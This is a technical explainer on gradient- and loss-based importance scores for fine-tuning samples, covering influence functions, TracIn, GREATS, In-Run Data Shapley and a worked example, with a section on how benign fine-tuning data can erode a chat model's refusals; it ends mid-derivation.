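# Gradient-based and loss-based estimates of training-sample importance in language model fine-tuning

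## What it means for a training sample to be important

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. Each training sample, or example, pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. Some samples teach the task, while others repeat what the model already knows or contain mistakes. A few change behaviour unrelated to the task, such as the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An importance score is a numerical estimate of how much a sample matters. Developers use these scores to rank samples, discard some, or give some more weight. The scores draw on two quantities already computed during training: the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the sample's response, and the gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce that loss.

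### One step of training

Write a sample as $z = (x, y)$, with prompt $x$ and response $y$, and write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The model produces text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the intended response:

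$$\ell(\theta; z) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and a token to which it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The prompt is used as context and adds no terms. Long responses have more total loss than short ones simply because they have more terms, so some methods divide by the number of tokens.

The per-sample gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z)$ is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter grows. Training moves the opposite way. In the plainest procedure, stochastic gradient descent, a step draws a batch of $b$ samples, averages their gradients and moves a short distance against the average:

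$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z_i)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A sample affects the model in this step only through its own term in the sum. That term has a length, the gradient norm, and a direction. A sample with a large norm can still have little effect if the gradients from the rest of the batch point the other way. In practice, optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's update using a running record of past gradients, so the sample's term is not applied exactly as written.

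### The counterfactual definition

A sample that changes the parameters a lot in one training step may still make little difference to the finished model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore define the effect of a training point as how the model's predictions would change if that point were missing from the data. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training on all $n$ samples and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training on all of them except $z$. For any quantity $f$ measured on a model, the importance of $z$ is then $f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$. A milder version of the experiment is to keep $z$, increase its weight in the training loss slightly, and measure the change in $f$.

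A sample's importance is defined only once $f$ is chosen. A worked arithmetic problem may matter a great deal if $f$ measures performance on a maths test and not at all if it measures refusals. In most of the methods that follow, $f$ is the loss on a target set, a collection of examples that represents the behaviour of interest, such as validation questions from the task or a list of harmful responses.

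Retraining the model without each sample in turn is impractical. A dataset of 10,000 samples would need 10,000 extra training runs, and those would cover only single removals. Removing two samples together may hurt the model even if removing either one alone would not, and 10,000 samples form about 50 million pairs. Importance scores are substitutes for retraining that take much less compute, and a fair test of any score is how well it predicts the results of retraining.

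### Selecting and reweighting

Once a developer has scores, there are two ways to act on them. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, a software framework that puts many such methods behind one interface, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \, \ell(\theta; z_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Reweighting keeps every sample and lets the weights $\lambda_i$ take any non-negative value. Selection is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Selection can require less computation because it can drop a sample before the model processes it, whereas reweighting must at least compute every sample's loss. It reduces computation less when the selection rule itself needs each candidate's current loss or gradient.

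Whether to score samples before or during training is a separate choice. An offline method ranks the data once, before training. This adds no computation to the training run, but the ranking stays the same even after the model has learned what it can from a sample. An online method scores samples during training, using the current model. In online batch selection, the trainer draws a large batch at each step and updates on only part of it. GREATS (Wang et al., 2024) uses gradients to select that part. The weighting rules of Sow et al. (2025) also work online, but set each sample's weight based on its current loss.

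### From loss ranks to gradient products

In *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2015) proposed choosing batches by loss. They found almost no earlier deep-learning work that sampled training items with unequal probabilities. Their method ranks all the training data by the most recent loss on each item, with the highest first, and the probability of drawing an item falls exponentially with rank. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it made training about five times faster with two different optimisers. The results were sensitive to how strongly the method favoured high-loss items. When the top-ranked item was $10^8$ times as likely to be drawn as the bottom one, training progressed quickly for ten epochs (each drawing as many items as the training set contains) and then stalled. Loshchilov and Hutter overcame this by regularly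 refreshing the stored losses. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the method did no better than ordinary shuffling.

Selecting samples by high loss does not take a target into account. A high loss means the model has not learned a sample, which can be true of a mislabelled digit as well as a difficult one.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang took over from robust statistics, start from the counterfactual instead. Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on $z$, and the parameters that minimise the training loss shift a little. The rate of that shift has a closed form, and the chain rule turns it into a rate of change for the loss on a target example $z'$:

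$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; z')^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the push from $z$ into the resulting shift in the trained parameters, accounting for how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. A negative value of the formula means that more weight on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so multiplying the formula by $-1/n$ estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would change after retraining without $z$. Koh and Liang compared these estimates with actual retraining for the 500 most influential training images of a simple MNIST classifier, and the two agreed closely.

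Forming and inverting the Hessian for a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training samples takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, and for a model with 7 billion parameters the matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by computing only its products with particular vectors. However, the derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, and a language model after a short fine-tuning run satisfies neither condition. They reported that the estimates stayed informative on a small neural network where these assumptions fail, which is encouraging but limited evidence for the much larger models used as chatbots.

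Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the training run as it happened. Suppose that one step trains on $z$ alone and so moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z)$. If the step is small, the loss on $z'$ falls by approximately

$$\ell(\theta_t; z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}; z') \approx \eta_t \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z') \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z)$$

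The dot denotes an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, in which case a step on $z$ also reduces the loss on $z'$. TracIn adds these inner products over every step that used $z$. Replaying a whole run is impractical, so the version used evaluates them only at a few saved checkpoints. On an MNIST network, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss from step to step. The gradient alignment score in later work, the inner product of a sample's gradient with the gradient of a target set, is the same quantity.

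Pruthi and colleagues also measured each sample's self-influence, the inner product of its gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared norm. They gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half when they used influence functions. Self-influence is therefore useful for finding errors, but a large gradient is not a reliable sign that a sample is valuable.

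TracIn divides the fall in loss over a training run among the samples, whereas Koh and Liang's influence functions estimate what a second run without a given sample would have produced. The two methods differ on near-copies, which are not rare in text. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) cites studies in which 3 to 14 percent of the tokens in web-crawled training sets recur almost word for word across documents. Deleting one of two identical samples hardly changes the model, so neither counts as important under a strict leave-one-out test, although the pair may matter a lot. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it.

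Leaving out the Hessian can introduce errors. When Koh and Liang removed it from their formula in a test that separates 1s from 7s, every training image with the target's label came out as helpful and every other image as harmful, although many images with the same label were actually harmful. The test looked only at the end of training and not at a sum over checkpoints, so it does not refute TracIn, but it shows that a gradient product alone can score a harmful sample as helpful because it resembles the target.

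In recent retraining experiments on language models, even scores that keep the Hessian, or an approximation of it, poorly predicted the effects of changing the training data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked fine-tuning samples by their influence on abstention, a model's readiness to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They then tested deletion and upweighting, the changes most users of importance scores have in mind. They took 2.5 percent of the data from each end of the ranking, deleted it or doubled its weight, and retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with the order of the data held fixed. The effects were weak and unstable, and some ran opposite to the prediction. Other weights did no better. The influence formula describes an infinitesimal change of weight at a minimum, so there was little reason to expect it to hold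 when a whole block of data was deleted.

### Samples that matter for safety

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo some of that training. This is safety degradation. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of such requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{a judge rates the model's response to } x \text{ unsafe}\right]$$

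and lower is safer. The judge is usually another language model. Searching responses for stock refusal phrases is cheaper, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that it undercounts refusals after fine-tuning, by an amount that depends on each model's style. A low ASR can mislead as well. As *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out, a model that refuses everything passes every such test, and careful studies therefore also count refusals of innocent prompts.

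Harmless training data can also cause the degradation. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. They counted only responses to which a GPT-4 judge gave the worst of five grades, a stricter criterion than most versions of ASR use. The share of such responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second instruction set, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the degradation.

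A safety-critical sample is one that noticeably strengthens or weakens refusal. Samples that preserve refusal typically pair a harmful request with a refusal. *DataRx* (2026) uses the term "safety-critical" only for these, and prefers those whose refusal carries a stronger refusal signal than the model's own response to the same request. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety samples into Alpaca, the rate of harmful responses from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Mixing in 1,000 did no better, and no mixture brought the rate close to the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning.

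Other samples make the model less likely to refuse but look harmless, so no content filter would catch them. They may resemble one sample in Luo and colleagues' abstention rankings that has a negative predicted effect. Its prompt is a question about whether two obscure pieces of music are alike, and its response is a vague comparison. The content is unobjectionable, but it trains the model to answer where it might have declined.

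Researchers disagree about how much individual benign samples matter to the loss of safety during fine-tuning. One line of research attributes the loss to a minority of outliers whose gradients conflict with the parameters behind refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) reports that the attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples, and that the damage was comparable whether the examples had the most gradient conflict, had the least, or were chosen at random. The paper concludes that outliers are sufficient for the collapse but not necessary. If that holds generally, removing the worst-ranked benign samples will not preserve refusal in a model trained on the rest.

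Scoring samples for safety is also difficult because ASR counts verdicts and so has no gradient. Methods must substitute something smooth, usually the loss on a target set of refusals or of harmful responses. Luo and colleagues did so for a 7-billion-parameter model and then retrained it. The unmodified run scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test that they report so that higher is safer. Deleting the samples with the most harmful predicted effect on refusal gave 0.825, as did deleting those with the most helpful predicted effect. Doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful samples raised the score to 0.863. The ranking proved useful only when they kept the prompts and rewrote the responses to oppose refusal, which lowered the score to 0.416 for the samples ranked most helpful, compared with 0.631 for random ones.

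## Scoring a sample by how its gradient lines up with a target

Pruthi and colleagues designed TracIn to explain a training run that had already finished, but a trainer can also use the same inner product before a step. The inner product of a candidate sample's gradient and a validation example's gradient predicts how far a step on that candidate would lower the validation loss. Pruthi and colleagues allow for this use, noting that their checkpoint formula also makes sense for a sample outside the training data, as an estimate of the influence it would have had.

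The TracIn paper calls the exact version of its method impractical because the developer must know the test example during training, whereas the paper aims to explain predictions on inputs that turn up later. This is less of an obstacle in fine-tuning, since a developer adapting a model to a task usually has at least a few examples of that task.

The exact version is hard to apply to batches because it assumes that each step trains on one sample with plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls unrealistic in practice. Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the exact fall in loss after a batch step among the samples in the batch. The first-order approximation avoids this problem by crediting each of the $b$ samples with its own inner product, multiplied by $\eta_t / b$. However, two copies of a sample then count exactly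 twice as much as one, so a trainer that always takes the top-ranked samples may fill its batch with near-copies. GREATS (Greedy Approximation Taylor Selection) keeps the TracIn inner product but subtracts a correction for overlap between samples.

### From validation loss to a score

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, start from the quantity they would ideally maximise at each training step. Let $v$ be a validation example, $B_t$ the large batch of candidates, and $g(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z)$ the gradient of a sample at the current parameters. The utility of a subset $S$ of the candidates is the fall in validation loss after one step on that subset:

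$$U(S) = \ell(\theta_t; v) - \ell\Big(\theta_t - \eta \sum_{z \in S} g(z);\; v\Big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ here absorbs the division by the number of samples. With several validation examples, $\ell(\cdot\,; v)$ stands for their combined loss.

The trainer wants the subset of $k$ samples with the highest utility, but there are far too many subsets to try. Keeping 8 of 16 candidates allows 12,870 choices, and keeping 64 of 128 allows about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$. Testing each subset would also require its own parameter update and pass over the validation data.

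A greedy algorithm reduces the number of trials to roughly $k$ times the size of the batch. It starts with an empty set, adds the sample that raises the utility most, and repeats until it has $k$ samples. If adding a sample never lowers the utility, and each sample adds less as the set grows, the greedy choice is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. Validation loss does not satisfy the first condition, because a step on the wrong sample can raise it. The guarantee therefore does not carry over automatically, but the greedy algorithm is still a reasonable heuristic.

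Even the greedy version is too slow if every trial needs a real update, so Wang and colleagues replace the trials with two Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a point by its slope there. Suppose that the loop has already chosen the set $S$, and write $\tilde\theta(S)$ for the parameters that a step on $S$ would produce. Adding $z$ moves those parameters by a further $-\eta\, g(z)$. To first order, the extra fall in validation loss is

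$$U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \approx \eta\, g(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde\theta(S); v)$$

The gradient of $z$ stays the one computed at $\theta_t$, because an ordinary training step computes all its gradients before it moves. The validation gradient, however, belongs to a model that does not exist yet. The second expansion estimates it from quantities at $\theta_t$:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde\theta(S); v) \approx g(v) - \eta\, H \sum_{z^* \in S} g(z^*)$$

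$H$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. Koh and Liang's influence formula uses the Hessian of the training loss and has to invert it, whereas here a multiplication is enough. Substituting one expansion into the other gives the GREATS score:

$$\text{score}(z \mid S) = \eta\, g(z) \cdot g(v) \;-\; \eta^2 \sum_{z^* \in S} g(z)^\top H\, g(z^*)$$

The first term is the single-step TracIn score of $z$, which does not depend on the rest of the batch. The second term lowers the score more as the gradient of $z$ becomes more similar to the gradients of samples already chosen, so a near-copy of a chosen sample loses part of its score. If the gradient of $z$ opposes that of a chosen sample, the score rises.

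The algorithm computes the first term for every candidate and picks the candidate with the highest value. It then subtracts $\eta^2\, g(z)^\top H\, g(z^*)$ from the score of each remaining candidate, where $z^*$ is the sample just picked, and picks again. After $k$ rounds it updates the model on the chosen samples. For large models, Wang and colleagues set $H$ to the identity matrix, which reduces the correction to an inner product of two training gradients, scaled by $\eta^2$. They compute all these inner products from a single backward pass, using a method they call the ghost inner product.

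### A worked example

In this example, the model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.5, and the Hessian is the identity matrix. The validation gradient is $g(v) = (2, 1.5)$, so the validation loss falls as either parameter decreases, and somewhat faster for the first. The trainer may keep two of three candidate samples.

| Sample | Gradient | First score | Score after A is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
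| A | (2, 0) | 2 | – |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| C | (0, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first score for A is $0.5 \times (2 \times 2 + 0 \times 1.5) = 2$. B is an exact copy of A, so it has the same score. A trainer that took the two highest scores would train on A and B.

GREATS picks A and then corrects the scores of the other two. The inner product of B's gradient with A's is 4, so B's score falls by $0.5^2 \times 4 = 1$. C's gradient is at right angles to A's, so its score stays the same and C goes into the batch. Equivalently, a step on A would change the validation gradient from $(2, 1.5)$ to $(1, 1.5)$. This would halve the slope along the first parameter, so the best remaining improvement lies along the second.

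We can check the choice exactly on a quadratic loss, $\ell(\theta; v) = \tfrac12 \lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$, whose gradient is the vector from the best parameters $\theta^*$ to the current ones. The loss starts at $\tfrac12 (2^2 + 1.5^2) = 3.125$. A step on A and C leaves the model at a displacement of $(1, 0.5)$ from $\theta^*$, with a loss of 0.625, a fall of 2.5. A step on A and B leaves it at $(0, 1.5)$, with a loss of 1.125, a fall of 2.0. The diverse pair, A and C, therefore reduces the loss more, although C had the lowest individual score of the three.

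### What the approximation leaves out

The scores in the example rank the pairs correctly but overstate the benefit. A and C score 2 and 1.5, for a total of 3.5, but the loss falls by only 2.5. A and B score 3 together, but the loss falls by only 2.0. The scores are too high because they treat the validation slope as constant while the model takes the step on $z$ itself. A full second-order expansion would subtract a further $\tfrac12 \eta^2\, g(z)^\top H\, g(z)$, which equals 0.5 for each of the three samples.

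The omission does not affect the order of the three gradients because they have the same length, but it can when lengths differ. Another sample, with gradient $(10, -10)$, would have a first score of $0.5 \times (20 - 15) = 2.5$, higher than A's, yet a step on it would overshoot and raise the quadratic loss by 22.5. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats a warning from 2020 that some outlying training examples have very large gradients and that inner products overestimate their influence. Dividing each inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which removes the effect of length. The cosine is 0.14 for the outlier and 0.8 for A. But the cosine no longer estimates a fall in loss, and a sample the model has nearly finished learning can score as high as one it has barely begun to learn.

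The identity matrix is a rough approximation of the Hessian. Wang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that Hessians are often diagonally dominant, especially near a minimum, meaning that the entries on the diagonal outweigh the others. But those entries need not be close to 1, and their size determines how much the correction matters. The learning rate was 0.5 in the worked example and 0.00002 in the MMLU experiments described below. At the lower rate, if the gradient of $z$ has similar inner products with $g(v)$ and with the gradient of a chosen sample, the correction is about one part in 50,000 of the score. Taken literally, the formula would then select almost the same samples as a plain TracIn ranking, except where candidates nearly tie or training gradients are far larger than validation gradients.

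Wang and colleagues checked the expansion on a GPT-2 model at training step 3,500. They sampled different subsets of a batch and compared the predicted fall in validation loss with the actual one. The first-order terms alone correlated with the actual fall, and adding the Hessian terms improved the correlation substantially. The formula they plotted keeps the Hessian, so the check supports the derivation more than the identity shortcut. Their fine-tuning ablations vary the number of validation examples, the batch size and the learning rate, but do not test the effect of removing the correction.

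Other methods also account for overlap between samples, but in different ways. Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection*, derive nearly the same two-term gain, also with an identity Hessian. They consider that the sample-by-sample greedy search requires too much computation, so they use the gain as a reward for choosing among several ready-made selection rules, some of which favour typical samples and others varied ones. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) treats selection as building one good update towards the target. It filters the candidates, then weights those that remain, so that redundant samples can share a contribution instead of each being either included or excluded.

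### Gradient norm and self-influence

Two older scores, the gradient norm $\lVert g(z) \rVert$ and its square, self-influence, use the sample's gradient without any target. At any single point in training, they rank samples identically. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describes a version of GradNorm, which it attributes to Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), that ranks a large batch by gradient norm and trains on the top $k$ samples. The rationale is that samples with tiny gradients barely change the model, so dropping them has little effect on training.

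The length of a gradient measures how much the sample would change the model, regardless of whether the change helps or hurts. In the worked example, A, B and C all have norm 2, so GradNorm gives them the same score. A fourth sample, D, with gradient $(-3, 0)$ would have the largest norm, so GradNorm would rank it first. But its inner product with the validation gradient is $-6$, its GREATS score is $-3$, and a step on D alone would raise the quadratic loss from 3.125 to 7.25.

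Whether a long gradient is a good sign also depends on how far training has gone. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, studied this in mT5, a multilingual model, during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of raw text. They shuffled the word order of 10,000 text samples in each of three languages and found that, in an already trained model, the scrambled versions had much higher self-influence on average than the originals. They then pretrained a new model on web text without the samples with the highest self-influence. This raised the score on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 49.1 to 51.6 when the final fine-tuning used only English data. Removing the samples with the lowest self-influence instead reduced the score to 47.9.

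Yet early in training a large gradient can also mark text from which the model still has much to learn. Thakkar and colleagues therefore reverse the preference partway through. Their method normalises the self-influence scores $s_i$ within a batch and gives each gradient a weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $\tau$ is positive in the first stage, so that high-scoring samples count for more, and negative afterwards. With this schedule the smaller of their two models improved on all five benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 3.9 points in the English-only setting. The larger model gained much more, but its unweighted version had scored below the smaller model on several of the tests, so some of that gain may reflect a poor baseline. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has long passed the early stage, which makes a large gradient there more likely to indicate an error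 or an outlier. A target gradient supplies the information that length lacks, since it gives the trainer a direction to compare with.

### Accuracy in the 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested GREATS on three fine-tuning tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B on a random 5 percent of the LESS mixture, which combines 270,000 samples from four public instruction datasets, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They trained Mistral-7B on 40 percent of the same mixture and tested it on TyDiQA. They trained Llama-3-8B on Alpaca and tested it on SAMSum, a dataset of dialogues to summarise. They kept the validation sets small, at 5, 10 and 16 examples respectively, to represent a developer who has too few task examples to train on directly.

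All three runs used LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. At each step, every selection method updated the model on half of the candidate batch. Regular training used the whole batch and thus learned from twice as many samples. The paper reports these test scores, in percent:

| Method | MMLU, average of 9 subjects | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Regular training | 50.4 | 54.3 |
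| Highest gradient norm | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| Highest loss | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| GREATS | 54.2 | 55.0 |

On MMLU, GREATS beat regular training by 3.8 points and highest-loss selection by 3.4. On TyDiQA, the margins were 0.7 and 0.3. The TyDiQA score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer.

The 3.8-point MMLU margin calls for some caution. It is an average over nine of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen at random. GREATS gained 6 points over regular training in each of sociology and chemistry, but nothing in clinical knowledge. Every subject score in the table is an even whole number, which would fit a test of 50 questions per subject. If so, the margin is 17 more correct answers out of 450. The table also gives no spread over repeated runs.

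The batches were also very small. For MMLU and TyDiQA, each step drew four candidates and kept two, so GREATS chose among six possible pairs, and the overlap correction could affect only the second pick. The experiment therefore only weakly tests this correction, which is what distinguishes GREATS from a TracIn ranking. It does support the simpler claim that alignment with a few validation examples identifies better training samples than loss or gradient norm does.

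Results measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, were more consistent than the accuracy scores. In all the fine-tuning settings, GREATS lowered test perplexity faster than the other methods, which included a loss-based method that uses a second, reference model and a method that picks the samples most similar in meaning to the validation examples. On MMLU, two validation examples were enough to keep test perplexity below that of regular training. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the exam questions have an unusual format, and two examples are enough to identify training samples that teach it. If so, part of the benefit comes from learning the format rather than the subjects.

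The gain was marginal in pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and took the 16 validation examples from the same collection. They attribute the small gain to this shared source. When the target resembles the average training sample, most candidates' gradients already point roughly towards the target's gradient, so selecting among them helps less.

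*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (October 2026) retested GREATS as a baseline for its own method and found small gains in fine-tuning too. Chen, Luo and colleagues kept 64 of 128 candidates per step, averaged four runs, and tested on MMLU, science questions, school mathematics and programming. GREATS averaged 54.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, against 54.2 for training on the full batch, and 68.9 against 68.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. Both gains of 0.4 points are about a tenth of the 2024 margin on MMLU, though the models, data and batch sizes differ.

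The retest also included a baseline missing from the 2024 accuracy table, training on a random half of each batch. Random selection scored 52.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting by highest loss or highest gradient norm scored 52.8 and 52.7 percent, hardly better than random selection and well below the full batch. GREATS therefore made up for the accuracy lost by training on half as much data and added a little more. The section "How the scores behave on noisy and repetitive data" discusses whether it keeps that advantage when some of the data are corrupted.

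### Adding up the scores over a training run

GREATS discards its scores after each step. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which keeps its scores to find out which samples helped over the whole run. The method is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Players join one by one, and each receives the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order. The values sum to the total payoff, players who contribute equally receive equal shares, and a player who never adds anything receives zero.

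Earlier versions for machine learning took the payoff to be the performance of the finished model. That required retraining on many subsets of the data, which is out of the question for a language model. In-Run Data Shapley takes the payoff to be the change in validation loss at one training step, calculates each sample's share, and sums the shares over all the steps in which the sample appeared. With the sign arranged so that a positive value means a helpful sample, the share at step $t$ is approximately

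$$\phi_t(z) \approx \eta_t\, g(z) \cdot g(v) \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g(z)^\top H \sum_{z_j \in B_t} g(z_j)$$

Without the second term, the sum over steps is TracIn, evaluated at every step and not just at saved checkpoints. The second term differs from the overlap correction in GREATS in two ways. It has a factor of one half, because GREATS assigns the whole overlap between two samples to whichever it picks later, while the Shapley value divides it equally between them. It also sums over the entire batch, including $z$, so it contains the self-term that GREATS omits.

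When the model in the worked example trains on A, B and C together, each sample receives a value of 1, and the total of 3 matches the actual fall in the quadratic loss. Without B, which is a copy of A, A's value rises to 1.5 while C's stays at 1. Including B therefore reduces A's value by a third. Plain TracIn would give A a value of 2 in both cases.

On a GPT-2 model, the first-order approximation was generally within 10 percent of the true change in loss at a step, and the second-order one within 4 percent. Wang and colleagues then used the scores to clean the Pile, a large text collection that had already been filtered. They trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion of its tokens and found that about 16 percent of the text samples had negative scores. A new model trained without those samples needed around 25 percent fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering with influence functions also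 sped up training, though slightly less.

Retraining is the right kind of test, and the result here is more encouraging than the weak effects Luo and colleagues found when they deleted fine-tuning samples. But this test was easier, because it removed about six times as large a share of the data and measured general test loss rather than a specific behaviour such as abstention.

The scores also showed that a sample's usefulness changes during training. With mathematical text as the validation target, general web pages scored positive for the first few steps, then negative, and finally near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that such pages teach basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs to learn only once. GREATS can follow these changes because it recomputes its scores at every step.

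Like TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley divides the result of one training run among its samples. It does not estimate what a run without a given sample would have produced, because each step's calculation starts from the parameters the actual run had reached, which every earlier sample helped produce. Removing an early sample would change all the later gradients, including those used to value other samples.

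### The need for a target

GREATS and In-Run Data Shapley both require validation data before training begins. Wang and colleagues list this as the first limitation of GREATS, but argue that such data is usually available in fine-tuning and domain adaptation. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) raises the same objection to In-Run Data Shapley, citing cases where the developer defines the validation set only after training. Saved checkpoints partly solve this problem for In-Run Data Shapley, as they do for TracIn, because the gradients can be recomputed later. They don't help GREATS, because it has to choose its samples before each training step.

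Some later methods construct a target instead. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a selection method for pretraining, searches the training corpus for samples that resemble the benchmarks of interest and uses their gradient as the target direction. It scores the update the optimiser would make rather than the raw gradient, because the two match only under plain gradient descent. To avoid filling a batch with similar samples, it draws candidates at random with probabilities that rise with the score.

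Chen and colleagues do without outside data altogether. They score each sample $z_j$ in a batch of size $B$ by its average inner product with the other candidates:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{i \neq j} g(z_i) \cdot g(z_j)$$

The target for $z_j$ must exclude $z_j$ itself. If the target were the average gradient of the whole batch, each score would include the sample's self-influence divided by $B$, and samples with large, erratic gradients would rank higher because of that term. The full method also corrects for overlap and weights the chosen samples. It averaged 56.5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B in the retest described above, 1.9 points more than GREATS. However, this kind of target reflects what is most common in the training data, so it cannot steer the model towards behaviour that is rare there.

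Even with good validation examples, their loss is an imperfect stand-in for performance on the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that GREATS usually improves downstream results as well as perplexity, but that the improvement is often minor. The loss averages over every token of a reference answer, whereas a test may depend on a single choice or on whether a program runs. Like ASR, such pass-or-fail outcomes have no gradient to optimise directly. In the retest by Chen and colleagues, GREATS was ahead of full-batch training on average but scored slightly below it on the programming benchmark with both models, at 28.6 against 29.3 percent and 45.1 against 45.8.

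## Computing gradient scores for billions of parameters

A per-sample gradient has one entry for every trainable parameter. In full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters, it takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing the gradients would take 1.8 terabytes for a batch of 128 candidates and 14 petabytes for a dataset of a million samples. LoRA makes gradients smaller because it trains only the matrices it adds to the model. In the GREATS experiments on Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues used LoRA matrices of rank 128, which give a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs about 1 million trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. But even with only one such layer in each of the model's 32 blocks, the gradient has more than 30 million entries per sample.

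Computing a separate gradient for each sample is also slow. A GPU is fast because it processes all the samples in a batch together. The backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradients, then returns only their sum, which is all that ordinary training needs. The obvious way to get separate gradients is to run one backward pass per sample, but this loses the speed gained from batching.

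GREATS can avoid both problems because it needs only the inner products between the gradients of samples in the same batch, not the gradients themselves. Offline methods compare a whole dataset with a target set, so they compress each gradient into a short list of numbers that they can store.

### Inner products without the gradients

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a vector of input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $s = W^\top a$. Let $b = \partial \ell / \partial s$ be the output gradient, the rate at which the sample's loss rises with each output. The weight $W_{jk}$ connects input $j$ to output $k$, so by the chain rule its gradient is $a_j b_k$. The layer's whole gradient is thus a multiplication table of two short vectors. For two samples, the inner product of these tables is

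$$\sum_{j,k} (a_{1j}\, b_{1k})(a_{2j}\, b_{2k}) = \Big(\sum_j a_{1j}\, a_{2j}\Big)\Big(\sum_k b_{1k}\, b_{2k}\Big) = (a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)$$

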